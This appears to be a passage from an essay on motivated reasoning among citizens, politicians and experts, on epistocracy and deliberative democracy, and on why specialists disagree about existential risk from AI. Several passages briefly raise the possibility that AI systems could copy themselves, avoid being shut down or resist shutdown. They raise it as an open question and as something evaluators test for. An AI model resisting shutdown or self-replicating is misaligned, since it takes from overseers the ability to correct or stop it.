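| Estimated share answering correctly | Most uncongenial result | Most congenial result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 32% | 83% | 51 |
| Citizens who had to justify their answer | 47% | 81% | 34 |
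| Politicians | 57% | 92% | 35 |
| Politicians who had to justify their answer | 44% | 98% | 54 |

Having to give reasons seems to have made citizens less biased, although the evidence is weak. It made politicians more biased, but only if they had been in office for at least five years. Councillors first elected the year before showed no such effect. When the figures were unwelcome, the experienced councillors more often argued from other considerations, such as fairness or staff training.

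Interest in politics does not explain this, because the citizens most interested in politics were the ones who improved when they had to give reasons. The researchers suggest that the job itself teaches politicians to defend a position, since voters and colleagues punish them for inconsistency. This can be reconciled with Kahan's account of judges, because both groups may acquire the habits their profession rewards, which are neutrality in the courts and loyalty in party politics. However, the comparison between new and experienced councillors was exploratory, and the two groups may differ in more than their time in office.

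### Officials, economists and climate scientists

Civil servants, like judges, are supposed to be impartial. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,053 staff of the World Bank and 825 of the Department for International Development, which then ran British foreign aid. Some staff read a table about a skin cream, while others saw the same numbers in a table about whether a higher minimum wage raises or lowers the incomes of the poorest 40% of people. The staff also placed their views on a ten-point scale from making incomes more equal to allowing larger differences as a reward for effort.

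The International Growth Centre's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals* reports that World Bank staff read the skin-cream table well but read the same numbers much less accurately when they concerned the minimum wage. Banuri and colleagues found confirmation bias that followed the staff's ideology. The researchers did not test whether the staff were protecting their standing in a group, and strong prior beliefs about the minimum wage could have had the same effect. Either way, working for an organization that requires impartial use of evidence did not prevent bias.

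Kahan could answer that most of these officials do not specialize in wages. But Banuri and colleagues also describe research on economists' estimates in their own field. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu used software to infer economists' politics from their earlier papers, and found that the inferred politics predicted the results in their later ones, such as estimates of how strongly taxes affect the income people report. Motivated reasoning may be the cause, or economists with different politics may cluster in different specialities, where they may learn different methods.

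There is also evidence that judges are less neutral at work than in Kahan's experiment. Banuri and colleagues cite a study by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which judges voted more ideologically when they sat with colleagues appointed by the same party than on a mixed panel. Kahan and colleagues distrust studies of real rulings, partly because the disputes that reach a court are unusually likely to divide judges. That is a reasonable objection to estimates of how often judges disagree, but it does not explain why the same judge would vote differently depending on who else is on the panel.

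Kahan and colleagues argue that their results give some reason to doubt the charge that climate scientists let their politics shape their findings. They add that only studies of the scientists themselves could settle the matter. They cite two from 2015, which suggest that scientists are less divided over climate change than the public is. The research on economists is a reason for caution, because it concerns specialists working on the questions they trained for.

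Professional training probably protects experts best against identity-protective reasoning when their field has settled methods for answering a question and their colleagues would notice a biased answer. Experts estimating how likely AI is to destroy humanity have little of this protection, because there are no past cases to check their estimates against.

### Two months of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes a project in April and May 2023 in which researchers tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree study a question together and look for evidence that would change their minds. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists. The institute found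 them through the foundation that paid for the project and through the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, exchanged arguments online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

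| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end. The discussions may not have caused even this modest change, because many participants attributed the changes in their forecasts to something other than the arguments they heard.

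Misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's post noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out its first point, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

The two sides also agreed on more than their forecasts for this century suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. People who were sceptical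 mainly out of loyalty to a sceptical group would have had little reason to concede a 30% chance of disaster, although a disaster centuries away is perhaps easy to concede.

One result fits identity-protective reasoning better, though it is ambiguous. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People who want to keep agreeing with their group would want to know this, but so would people who think their colleagues are well informed.

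Discussion may have helped the aid officials more, since in a further experiment by Banuri and colleagues it seemed able to reduce some of their biases. Officials who misread a table can be shown the correct calculation, whereas nobody in the AI project could show anyone else the right answer. That difference may be enough to explain why weeks of discussion achieved so little there.

### Causes, forecasts and values

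The project involved only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied a much larger debate, using language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, company founders and others. They found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except those from the same speaker, and looked for where the two arguments contradicted each other.

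People disagreed about some kinds of claim much more often than others. If they had disagreed equally often about every kind, a kind that made up a tenth of the arguments would have accounted for a tenth of the disagreements.

| Type of claim about existential risk | Expected share of basic disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 29% | 40% |
| What will happen | 11% | 26% |
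| What is true now | 39% | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 17% | 11% |

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. Their estimates of the danger from AI are at opposite extremes, but both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved systems could contain the damage from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks AI systems will eventually rewrite themselves, and that nobody will get a second chance after a failure.

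Koçak and colleagues argue that explanations based on cultural worldviews would not have predicted so little disagreement over values. This is not quite fair to Kahan, whose theory is about how people with different values come to disagree about facts and causes. Americans who argue over whether a gun ban cuts crime all want less crime. One would therefore expect a debate about causes and forecasts whether or not the speakers were protecting an identity. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about the speakers' motives, because they studied only what people said in public.

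### Politics, camps, money or different starting points

Honest differences in prior belief could explain most of the disagreement. According to the institute, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals. Freitas Groff's comparisons alone produced estimates that span nearly the whole gap between the two groups. But people may also choose the comparison that gives the answer they want.

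Party politics is a less obvious explanation, because a specialist's view of AI does not clearly signal which party they support. But Kahan's judges and lawyers divided by worldview on questions outside their own field, and predicting how society will respond to AI is well outside computer science. Researchers could test whether worldview affects AI specialists in the same way by adding the four worldview questions Kahan put to the judges to a survey of specialists, and checking whether the answers predict risk estimates among people who do the same kind of work.

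Professional camps may matter more than political parties. Koçak and colleagues mention "boomers", who see AI mainly as an opportunity, "doomers", who fear extinction, and advocates of "responsible development", some of whom consider talk of extinction a distraction from lost jobs and misinformation. If someone's employer, friends and online contacts all belong to one camp, changing her mind could harm her as much as it would harm the refinery worker in Oklahoma City. However, people also join a camp because they already agree with it. To separate these effects, researchers would have to record people's risk estimates before they join a camp and track how those estimates change afterwards.

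Financial interests raise the same difficulty and can favour either answer. Someone who owns shares in an AI company gains if the public thinks its products are safe, while someone whose salary comes from a safety organization needs the danger to seem real. Status may matter as well. Another commenter on the institute's post argued that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. Superforecasters could raise their estimates to 2% or 3% without much embarrassment. But they are known for avoiding dramatic predictions, so they also have a reputation to protect.

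Researchers could use Thaler's method to test for motives without knowing which specialists are right. Specialists would estimate some measurable fact about AI, such as how often a model disobeys instructions in a test, by giving a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They would then get a message that the true figure was higher or lower. If worried specialists mostly trusted bad news and sceptical ones mostly trusted good news, prior beliefs could not explain the difference.

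In another test, participants in the collaboration looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their forecasts. One of the best was a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group that AI can do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

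A widening gap would not by itself be a sign of bias. Suppose both groups agree that such a finding is 20 times more probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the sceptics should then move from 0.12% to 2.3% and the concerned group from 20% to 83%. The gap would grow from 20 points to 81, even though both groups had treated the evidence in the same way. A motive would be suggested if a participant said in advance how much such a finding would change her estimate, then found reasons not to change it when the finding came.

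## The case for rule by the knowledgeable, premise by premise

Professional training seems to protect people's judgment in some fields but not in others, so a country still has to decide how much power to give those who know most about a danger. Epistocrats would give them more than other citizens. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most voters know little about politics, and their ignorance leads to bad decisions.
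2. It is possible to test who has the relevant knowledge.
3. People who have this knowledge judge political questions better.
4. They should therefore have more political power.

The evidence on cultural cognition bears mainly on whether knowledgeable people judge better, but the other steps have difficulties of their own.

### Brennan's argument from juries

The political philosopher Jason Brennan gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Against Democracy* (2017, first published in 2016). He starts from criminal trials and asks readers to imagine five bad juries, which *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022) describes. The first ignores the evidence, the second reasons from wishful thinking or conspiracy theories, and the third cannot follow the case. The fourth convicts because it dislikes people of the defendant's race, and the fifth has taken a bribe. Nobody would think any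 of these verdicts should stand. Brennan argues that electorates behave in the same five ways, so citizens have a right to a competent electorate just as defendants have a right to a competent jury.

Brennan's comparison with juries supports a right to a competent electorate better than it supports his remedy of giving the ignorant fewer votes. Courts summon jurors more or less at random, remove anyone with an obvious stake in the outcome and present the evidence to the rest. They don't test jurors on law or forensic science. Someone could accept everything Brennan says about juries and conclude instead that voters need better evidence.

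Brennan sorts citizens into three types. "Hobbits" know and care little about politics. "Hooligans" follow politics closely, the way fans follow their team. Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian technocrats* quotes his remark that they consider the other side "stupid, evil, selfish, or at best, deeply misguided". "Vulcans" reason about politics as a good scientist would and base their opinions on evidence.

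Brennan uses the research on partisan bias to support his case. If most people who follow politics are hooligans, persuading hobbits to take more interest in politics will not make them good voters. His definition of a competent voter, which Kogelmann quotes, includes evaluating information "in a moderately rational, unbiased way". But the exams he suggests mostly test knowledge, which hooligans have plenty of.

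### Does ignorance change what voters choose?

The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* that political ignorance is mostly rational. One vote almost never decides an election, so studying the candidates brings a voter little benefit. Kahan's incentive argument starts from the same fact. Bryan Caplan adds that voters' mistakes about economics tend to run in the same direction, so they do not cancel out in a large electorate.

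Some political scientists reply that voters manage well enough with shortcuts, such as following a party they trust. This implies that they would vote the same way if they knew more. Ahlstrom-Vij (2023) explains in *Political Knowledge* that researchers test this by giving people a short political quiz and estimating how scores relate to votes among people of the same age, sex, income and education. They then calculate how everyone would vote with a perfect score.

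The estimated changes are usually a few percentage points. In American presidential elections, Democrats did almost two points better, and incumbents almost five points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. In six Swedish elections, full information would have helped the right by an average of 2.7 points and probably changed two results. Ahlstrom-Vij himself estimated that full information would have added 4.3 points to the Remain vote in the 2016 Brexit referendum. When he dropped 431 respondents whose answers the model predicted badly, the figure rose to 6.5, so the estimate depends a good deal on statistical choices.

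Ignorance probably changes some votes, but the method may exaggerate the effect. It assumes that a person who learned more would think like knowledgeable people of the same age, income and education. If those people learned about politics because they were already keen partisans, the estimate includes the effect of their partisanship as well as the effect of their knowledge.

Better-informed voters may not get better government either. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* uses formal models to show that politicians adapt when voters become more informed or more rational, which can make government better or worse. For example, a minister who knows voters are watching each decision may choose the policy that looks competent over one she has private reasons to think is safer.

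Not everyone who worries about voter ignorance wants epistocracy. Somin thinks modern government is too large for even the most knowledgeable voters to keep track of, so he proposes making it smaller.

### Who would get more power

Epistocrats have proposed several ways of giving knowledge more weight.

| Form | Who decides | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Voter exam | People who pass | Nobody else may vote |
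| Extra votes | Everyone | People with more education or higher test scores get more votes |
| Veto council | A few people who pass a demanding exam | They can strike down laws but cannot make them |
| Simulated informed public | Everyone, indirectly | Statisticians estimate what voters would choose if they knew more |
| Lottery with training | A random sample of citizens | They study the options and then vote |
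| Insulated agency | Appointed specialists | They decide technical matters without pressure from voters |

Brennan suggests that a voter exam could use the questions political scientists already ask in surveys, or the American citizenship test. Caplan has proposed letting the president's Council of Economic Advisers veto laws it considers uneconomical. The economist Garett Jones defends agencies insulated from politics, above all independent central banks, which he credits with lower inflation and fewer financial crises than banks under political control.

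Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, calls an institution epistocratic if it officially requires knowledge or expertise for a role, which includes courts and much of the civil service. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, defend representative government itself as a special form of epistocracy. Under definitions this broad, almost everyone accepts some epistocracy, and the dispute is over how much to have and for which decisions.

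A voter exam depends on examiners being able to identify informed voters. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that a quiz can do this even if nobody needs the particular facts in it. For example, people who follow British politics usually know that the Liberal Democrats favour proportional representation, though knowing this is not essential to voting well. Five such questions work about as well as a longer test.

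That works in a survey, where nobody gains from a high score. Kogelmann points out that a trait stops being a good sign of something once people are rewarded for acquiring it. He imagines a government that treats volunteering as proof of good character and gives volunteers the vote. People who only want political power then start volunteering, so volunteering no longer distinguishes them from people of good character. A quiz has the same weakness, because parties could drill their supporters on the answers. Kogelmann also argues that competent voters need the motivation to do what is right, and no exam can check for that because test-takers can lie.

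### Do knowledgeable people judge better?

*Are knowledgeable voters better voters?* (Hannon, 2022) argues that the people who know most about politics also tend to be the most partisan, and that strong partisanship corrupts political thinking. Some forms of epistocracy would therefore give more power to the most dogmatic citizens. Hannon concedes that a highly restrictive form might avoid this, but only by excluding more people than epistocrats would like.

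Hannon's main evidence is a 2006 study by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge. They found that people who scored well on a 17-question political quiz were more likely than others to seek out arguments they agreed with, and spent more effort attacking those they disliked. Their opinions also became more extreme. In Hannon's view, partisanship leads people both to learn about politics and to reason in a biased way. Ahlstrom-Vij notes that Taber and Lodge give knowledge itself a larger role, because it helps people counter unwelcome arguments.

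Gibbons replies that these studies require little knowledge for someone to count as knowledgeable. Taber and Lodge split their participants in half by score on a quiz that included questions such as what share of Congress can override a presidential veto. An Italian study asked only three questions. Members of a veto council would know far more, and Gibbons says the studies leave open whether such people are biased. He concedes that this isn't evidence that they are unbiased. The studies of professionals are closer to the case he has in mind, and their results are mixed. Judges were fair on legal problems, but Danish councillors and World Bank staff misread figures that conflicted with their politics.

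He also questions whether less knowledgeable people are any better. Taber and Lodge warned against concluding that they are, because their less knowledgeable participants held opinions about as extreme as those of the most knowledgeable. Voters with little information do respond more to events, for instance by rewarding a president when the economy is strong. But they often look only at the economy's recent performance, so their readiness to change their minds doesn't mean they respond well to evidence.

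Gibbons proposes selecting people for fairness as well as knowledge. Examiners could check whether candidates change their minds when they should and can state their opponents' best case accurately. Such tests would cost too much for a whole electorate, but a government could afford them for a small council. People who passed could still disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI, concerned and sceptical participants could summarize each other's arguments well, but their final estimates still differed by a factor of about 200.

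Ahlstrom-Vij argues that dogmatism protects knowledge in an environment full of lies. In his simulation, 500 people each receive 100 political messages. Less knowledgeable people accept every message, while knowledgeable people are dogmatic and accept only those from their own party. Each person gains a point for accepting a truth and loses one for accepting a falsehood. If 30% of messages are true, the less knowledgeable people average −40. The knowledgeable people average −20 because they accept half as many messages.

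However, hearing fewer messages for any reason would have the same effect. A hobbit who ignored politics altogether would finish at 0, ahead of both groups. The simulation also assumes that both parties are equally truthful. If 30% of the messages from a dogmatic person's own side are true and 70% of the other side's are, she believes only the less truthful side and still ends at −20, while someone who believes everything ends at 0.

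### What the failed replications change

If skill does not make bias worse, Hannon's case weakens, though less directly than Kahan's, because most of the replications measured numeracy and Hannon is concerned with political knowledge. In the large replication by Stagnaro and colleagues, more numerate people read both welcome and unwelcome figures more accurately, which supports the epistocrat's argument.

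But the same result means that a numeracy test would not screen out biased people, and bias matters if the people who pass lean to one side. Suppose they read a table 9 percentage points less accurately when they dislike the result, roughly as in that replication. When half of them dislike the right answer, the two sides' biases offset each other in the average. If 70% of them dislike it, average accuracy falls by

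9 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 1.8 points

Selecting skilled people would still be worthwhile if it raised accuracy by more than 1.8 points for other reasons, which seems likely for a task like this. So Gibbons has the stronger argument about reading figures. But judging a risk also involves deciding which figures to trust and how to interpret them, and the selected group's lean can matter much more in those decisions.

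### A more knowledgeable electorate

The 2012 climate and nuclear survey gives an idea of what selecting voters by knowledge would do. Suppose a government limited voting to the top 38% of scorers in science literacy and numeracy. If scores follow a bell curve, these voters' average score would be one standard deviation above the national average. Letting everyone vote but giving higher scorers extra votes would raise the vote-weighted average by the same amount if each additional standard deviation multiplied a person's votes by about 2.7.

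The combined score explained about 1% of the variation in concern about climate change and 9% for nuclear power. The square roots of these figures give the sizes of the correlations, which are about −0.1 and −0.3. Multiplying the correlations by the standard deviations of the risk ratings, 3.4 and 3.0 points, shows that concern fell by about 0.3 and 0.9 points for each standard deviation increase in the score. The gaps below compare people one standard deviation from the average on both worldview scales, as before.

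| On the 0–10 scale | Whole public | More knowledgeable electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of climate risk | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Average rating of nuclear risk | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Gap between opposed worldviews, climate | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Gap between opposed worldviews, nuclear | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The more knowledgeable electorate would be less worried about climate change and nuclear power than the whole public is, and more divided over both. It would also rate climate change as slightly more dangerous than nuclear power, whereas the whole public rates nuclear power as the greater danger.

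About half of the fall in concern about climate change comes from who gets to vote, because high scorers include slightly more hierarchical individualists. Among people with an average worldview, a score one standard deviation higher goes with a rating only about 0.14 points lower. For nuclear power, the fall among people with the same worldview is still about 0.8 points.

A real exam could shift the mix of voters further. Kogelmann quotes Brennan as expecting that the people who passed would be "disproportionately white, upper-middle- to upper-class, educated, employed males". White men with a hierarchical worldview are the Americans least worried about industrial and technological risks, so an exam like this could lower the electorate's concern about those risks even if no one learned anything new about them.

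It is hard to say whether the new electorate would judge better. Someone who thinks the public exaggerates the danger of nuclear power would welcome its lower rating, but many climate scientists would regret the lower rating for climate change. No rating is correct, because the scale mixes the likelihood of harm with how much the harm matters.

Checking the electorate's judgment requires an independent standard, and the obvious one is what specialists have concluded. But if specialists are reliable on the question, a government can ask them directly and does not need an electorate of people who score well on science tests.

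An epistocrat could answer that examiners should check the test on settled questions and then trust it on open ones. That is sensible if knowledge affects judgment in the same way on both. The surveys suggest that it often does not on politically coded questions, since people who know more agree more about vaccines but disagree more about the climate. An exam that picked out good judges of vaccine safety might fail to pick out good judges of climate risk.

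### Sunstein and Kahan on fear and values

Insulated agencies avoid some of these problems because they do not need to select an electorate. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended them by arguing that people overrate dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely a harm is and become more extreme when they talk with people who agree with them. He therefore wanted politically insulated experts to regulate risks by comparing costs and benefits.

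Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that much of what Sunstein calls irrational fear expresses people's values. On their view, expert cost–benefit analysis corrects factual errors but also separates the law from the public's ideas of a good society. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan gives the example of gun control. He thinks egalitarians demand it more because they abhor what guns stand for than because they are sure it will save lives. Experts may know more about how many people guns kill, but they have no special authority over what kind of society the law should favour.

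The *Harvard Law Review* published the exchange in 2006. Sunstein's response, *Misfearing* (2006), argued that cultural cognition is itself a product of limited rationality. People from different cultures fear different things largely because they pick up beliefs from those around them, and beliefs acquired this way can be wrong. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006) answered that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular views of risk as failures of reasoning.

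Both sides are right about some people. Consider a woman who opposes a nuclear plant near her town because she expects it to leak. If she would accept the plant on learning that it was safe, correcting her mistake respects her values. If she would still object because she does not want one large company to dominate the town, an engineering study would not address her objection. A regulator who hears only that she is "afraid of nuclear power" cannot tell which is true. In a later paper on gun control, Kahan stresses that people who have the facts wrong choose badly by their own values, which is closer to Sunstein's position than Kahan's 2005 essays were.

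Kahan also conceded to Sunstein at the time that public demands about risk can be unjust, for instance when people want a law mainly to mark others as deviant, and that a liberal state should not officially take one culture's side. The dry language of costs and benefits might keep the peace by hiding the cultural conflict. Kahan described himself as "very uncertain and ambivalent" about this defence. It justifies giving experts power even if they judge no better than anyone else, so it is not really an epistocratic argument. It would also stop working once the public noticed that the experts had politics of their own, as Kahan says they do.

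### A competence test for judging AI risk

An exam on AI could cover how developers train a model, what researchers have found in safety tests and how to update a probability on new evidence. This would exclude people who know nothing about the subject. But Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who hold opposite views of the danger, would presumably both pass, so the exam would not resolve the main disagreement.

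To narrow it, examiners would have to ask about the disputed points, such as whether advanced systems will resist being shut down. Their choice of correct answers would then largely decide what the people who passed believed about the danger. The Taiwanese quiz did this on a small scale when it took a point off anyone who thought AI could take over the world. Kahan's remedy for the evolution question was to ask what the theory holds instead of what the respondent believes. That does not help here, because AI specialists have no agreed theory of catastrophic risk.

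A government could instead select people with good forecasting records. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's, and the two groups' records do not show which group to choose.

The choice of examiner would be just as contentious. AI companies have much of the relevant knowledge, but they also sell the products. Academic specialists disagree with one another, including about who knows best on catastrophic AI risk. A government agency would struggle to keep both parties' trust, since Americans' trust in their country's regulation of AI already differs by party. Landa and Pevnick note that people commonly reject epistocracy because citizens can reasonably disagree about who knows best, and because those who know more may be biased.

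Gibbons could instead rely only on institutions with a good record. He cites Jones's advice to delegate decisions when technical details are crucial and the debate is more about facts than values. Part of AI policy fits this description. An agency could test whether models can copy themselves or avoid shutdown, and outsiders could repeat its tests and find its mistakes. But an agency that estimates the chance of human extinction cannot build up a record, because it gets no feedback like the monthly inflation figures a central bank receives. There is also the question of how much delay to accept if China might pull ahead. That is partly a question of values, so politicians would decide it under Jones's advice.

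A government might do better to choose its judges early, before most people know which view of AI risk belongs to which party. The two parties would find it easier to agree on an exam if neither could predict whom it would favour. But as with nanotechnology, the first people to learn about AI may be those who worry least about new technologies, so an early exam might mainly select people who like AI.

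The people it selected could also learn to take sides later, as long-serving Danish councillors may have done. Long terms would protect members of an AI council from being dismissed for an unpopular estimate, but their own loyalties could still bias their estimates.

Choosing citizens by lottery and then teaching them about AI would avoid favoring enthusiasts. But the citizens might still disagree, because even balanced information can divide people who start without firm opinions, as it did in the nanotechnology experiment.

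## The case for democratic judgment, premise by premise

Epistemic democrats would let randomly chosen citizens judge a danger without expecting each one to judge well alone. They argue that people who know different things correct one another, and that someone who cannot follow the science can still work out which scientists to trust. Political coding threatens both claims, so the case for democratic judgment depends partly on whether organized discussion or some other remedy can counteract it.

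### Varied judges and trustworthy experts

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a group solving a problem often gains more from members who think differently than from members who are individually clever, because clever people with the same training tend to get stuck at the same point. Suppose a town wants to know why one street keeps flooding. Three engineers may all examine the size of the drains. A postal worker may have noticed that leaves block the grating every autumn, and a shopkeeper may remember that the flooding began when a neighbour paved over a garden. Nobody can tell in advance whose knowledge will matter, so Landemore would include everyone, or a random sample if the public is too large for one conversation. Voting also helps, provided people's errors are independent enough to cancel out.

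The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explained in a 2011 article how lay people can assess scientific testimony. A citizen who cannot evaluate a climate model can still check whether a speaker has trained and published in the relevant field. She can look for conflicts of interest, see whether he answers his critics or just repeats himself, and find out whether most specialists agree with him. Anderson thought anyone with a secondary education and internet access could do this for climate change. She accepted that many Americans had not done so, and counted cultural cognition among the likely reasons.

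Political coding leaves citizens as varied as before, but makes them less willing to learn from people on the other side. It also changes how they choose experts. Every author in Kahan's book experiment had credentials that would pass Anderson's tests, yet participants doubted those whose conclusions they disliked. When people choose their sources this way, those on the same side tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote may only show which side is larger.

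Kahan's 2015 test of climate knowledge, which mostly asked what climate scientists believe, suggests that people are better at finding out what experts think than this implies. Kahan reports that 81% of respondents knew that scientists expect global warming to flood many coastal regions, and even conservative Republicans with average scores had a better than 70% chance of knowing this. Liberals and conservatives also shared many mistakes. Only 31% of respondents knew that scientists do not expect warming to cause more skin cancer. People seem to have picked up the general message that scientists consider warming dangerous, and to have attributed almost any alarming claim to them.

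Kahan thinks this general message is all that voters need. But the respondents who knew most about climate science were the most divided over whether humans are causing the warming. This is a difficulty for Anderson, who assumes that people who have identified the experts will believe them.

### Does discussion bring opponents together?

The best-known test of discussion between political opponents was America in One Room, a long weekend at a Dallas hotel in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* They gathered 526 registered voters from a random sample for a Deliberative Poll, in which participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefings, talk in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the questionnaire again in private. A control group of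 844 answered the same questions without attending.

Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. On 26 of them, Democrats and Republicans started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties were closer together on 22 of the 26, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant.

| Policy area | Polarized proposals | Average party gap before | Average party gap after |
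|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The average gap between the parties shrank by nearly a quarter, and both parties moved. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 82% to 59%. People who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on every polarized proposal. They could only move toward the middle, but they moved significantly more than similar people in the control group.

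The gap narrowed least on the environment, where most of the proposals concerned climate change. The parties came no closer on a Green New Deal or on expanding oil and gas production. One would expect this if opinions on climate are unusually strong signals of identity, but six proposals are too few to establish that they are.

These ratings measure which policies people favoured, not what they believed about the facts. Two people can agree on an emissions tax while disagreeing about how fast the planet is warming. An epistemic democrat also needs to show that people are nearer the truth, and a smaller gap doesn't establish that.

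Fishkin and colleagues argue that discussion matters more than the briefing papers. In earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the two separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. In the nanotechnology experiment, balanced information without discussion made people's opinions more polarized. Fishkin and colleagues think that people try harder to be accurate when they have to give reasons to others. In the Danish experiments, having to justify an answer seemed to reduce bias among citizens but increase it among long-serving councillors, so a panel of ordinary people may benefit more from discussion than a committee of politicians.

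Discussion can also make people more extreme. Cass Sunstein calls this the "law of group polarization" and gives two reasons for it. People who already agree hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they shift their opinions to fit in with the group. In 2005 he, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this on about 60 residents of Colorado. They had liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups of like-minded people. Afterward, members of these groups agreed more with one another and held more extreme views, and the gap between the two cities' views widened.

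Like-minded groups do not always behave this way. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä ran an experiment in Finland in which every group discussed immigration with a moderator, rules and balanced information. Even groups made up entirely of immigration opponents did not become more hostile to it. A well-run discussion may therefore prevent some of the harm Sunstein describes, but conversations among friends do not have a moderator.

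Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that within ten months of the Dallas weekend, participants' policy views had largely returned to where they began. So had their feelings about the other party, which had warmed by about 13 to 14 points on a 100-point scale over the weekend. When asked how they planned to vote in 2020, participants favoured Joe Biden by 28 points, while the control group favoured him by 4. But participants had been more educated and slightly more liberal than the control group from the start, so the weekend may not account for all of that difference.

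Fishkin and colleagues reply that a panel exists to advise while its members have the arguments fresh in their minds, so it does not matter if they later drift back to their earlier views. That is a good answer for a panel that makes one recommendation. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants discussion to reduce division across the whole electorate, since voters would have to repeat the exercise before every election.

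### Public discussions of AI

Several Deliberative Polls since 2023 have been about AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports on a forum about chatbots that Meta set up, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta, Microsoft and other companies supported a later forum in which Americans and Indians discussed AI agents, according to Stanford FSI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67.

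The lab's summary of the 2025 poll does not report whether Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. Even if they did, this would reveal little about catastrophic risk, because the forums were about how companies should design and use their products. Participants could draw on their own experience of applying for a job or talking to a chatbot. Nobody has comparable experience of losing control of an AI system more capable than people.

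*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did ask about extinction, but it surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk, which was very different from a random sample. Nate Soares, the speaker, co-wrote both the study and the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI. About 180 people attended, and only 89 answered the questions both before and after the talk.

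Those 89 people were already worried before Soares spoke. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% in 2023, although the Harvard question also included the assumption that nobody would do much to restrain AI companies. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed.

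After the event, the median answer was one step higher, in the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers' estimates shifted most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

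The interviewer put counterarguments to Soares, but no opposing expert spoke. The study suggests that a good advocate can persuade interested newcomers, but not that a balanced discussion would persuade them too. Participants were not asked about their politics, so the study cannot show whether people on the left and right reacted differently. The Harvard audience is also an extreme example of self-selection. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues for random selection because people who choose to speak up are likely to be unrepresentative.

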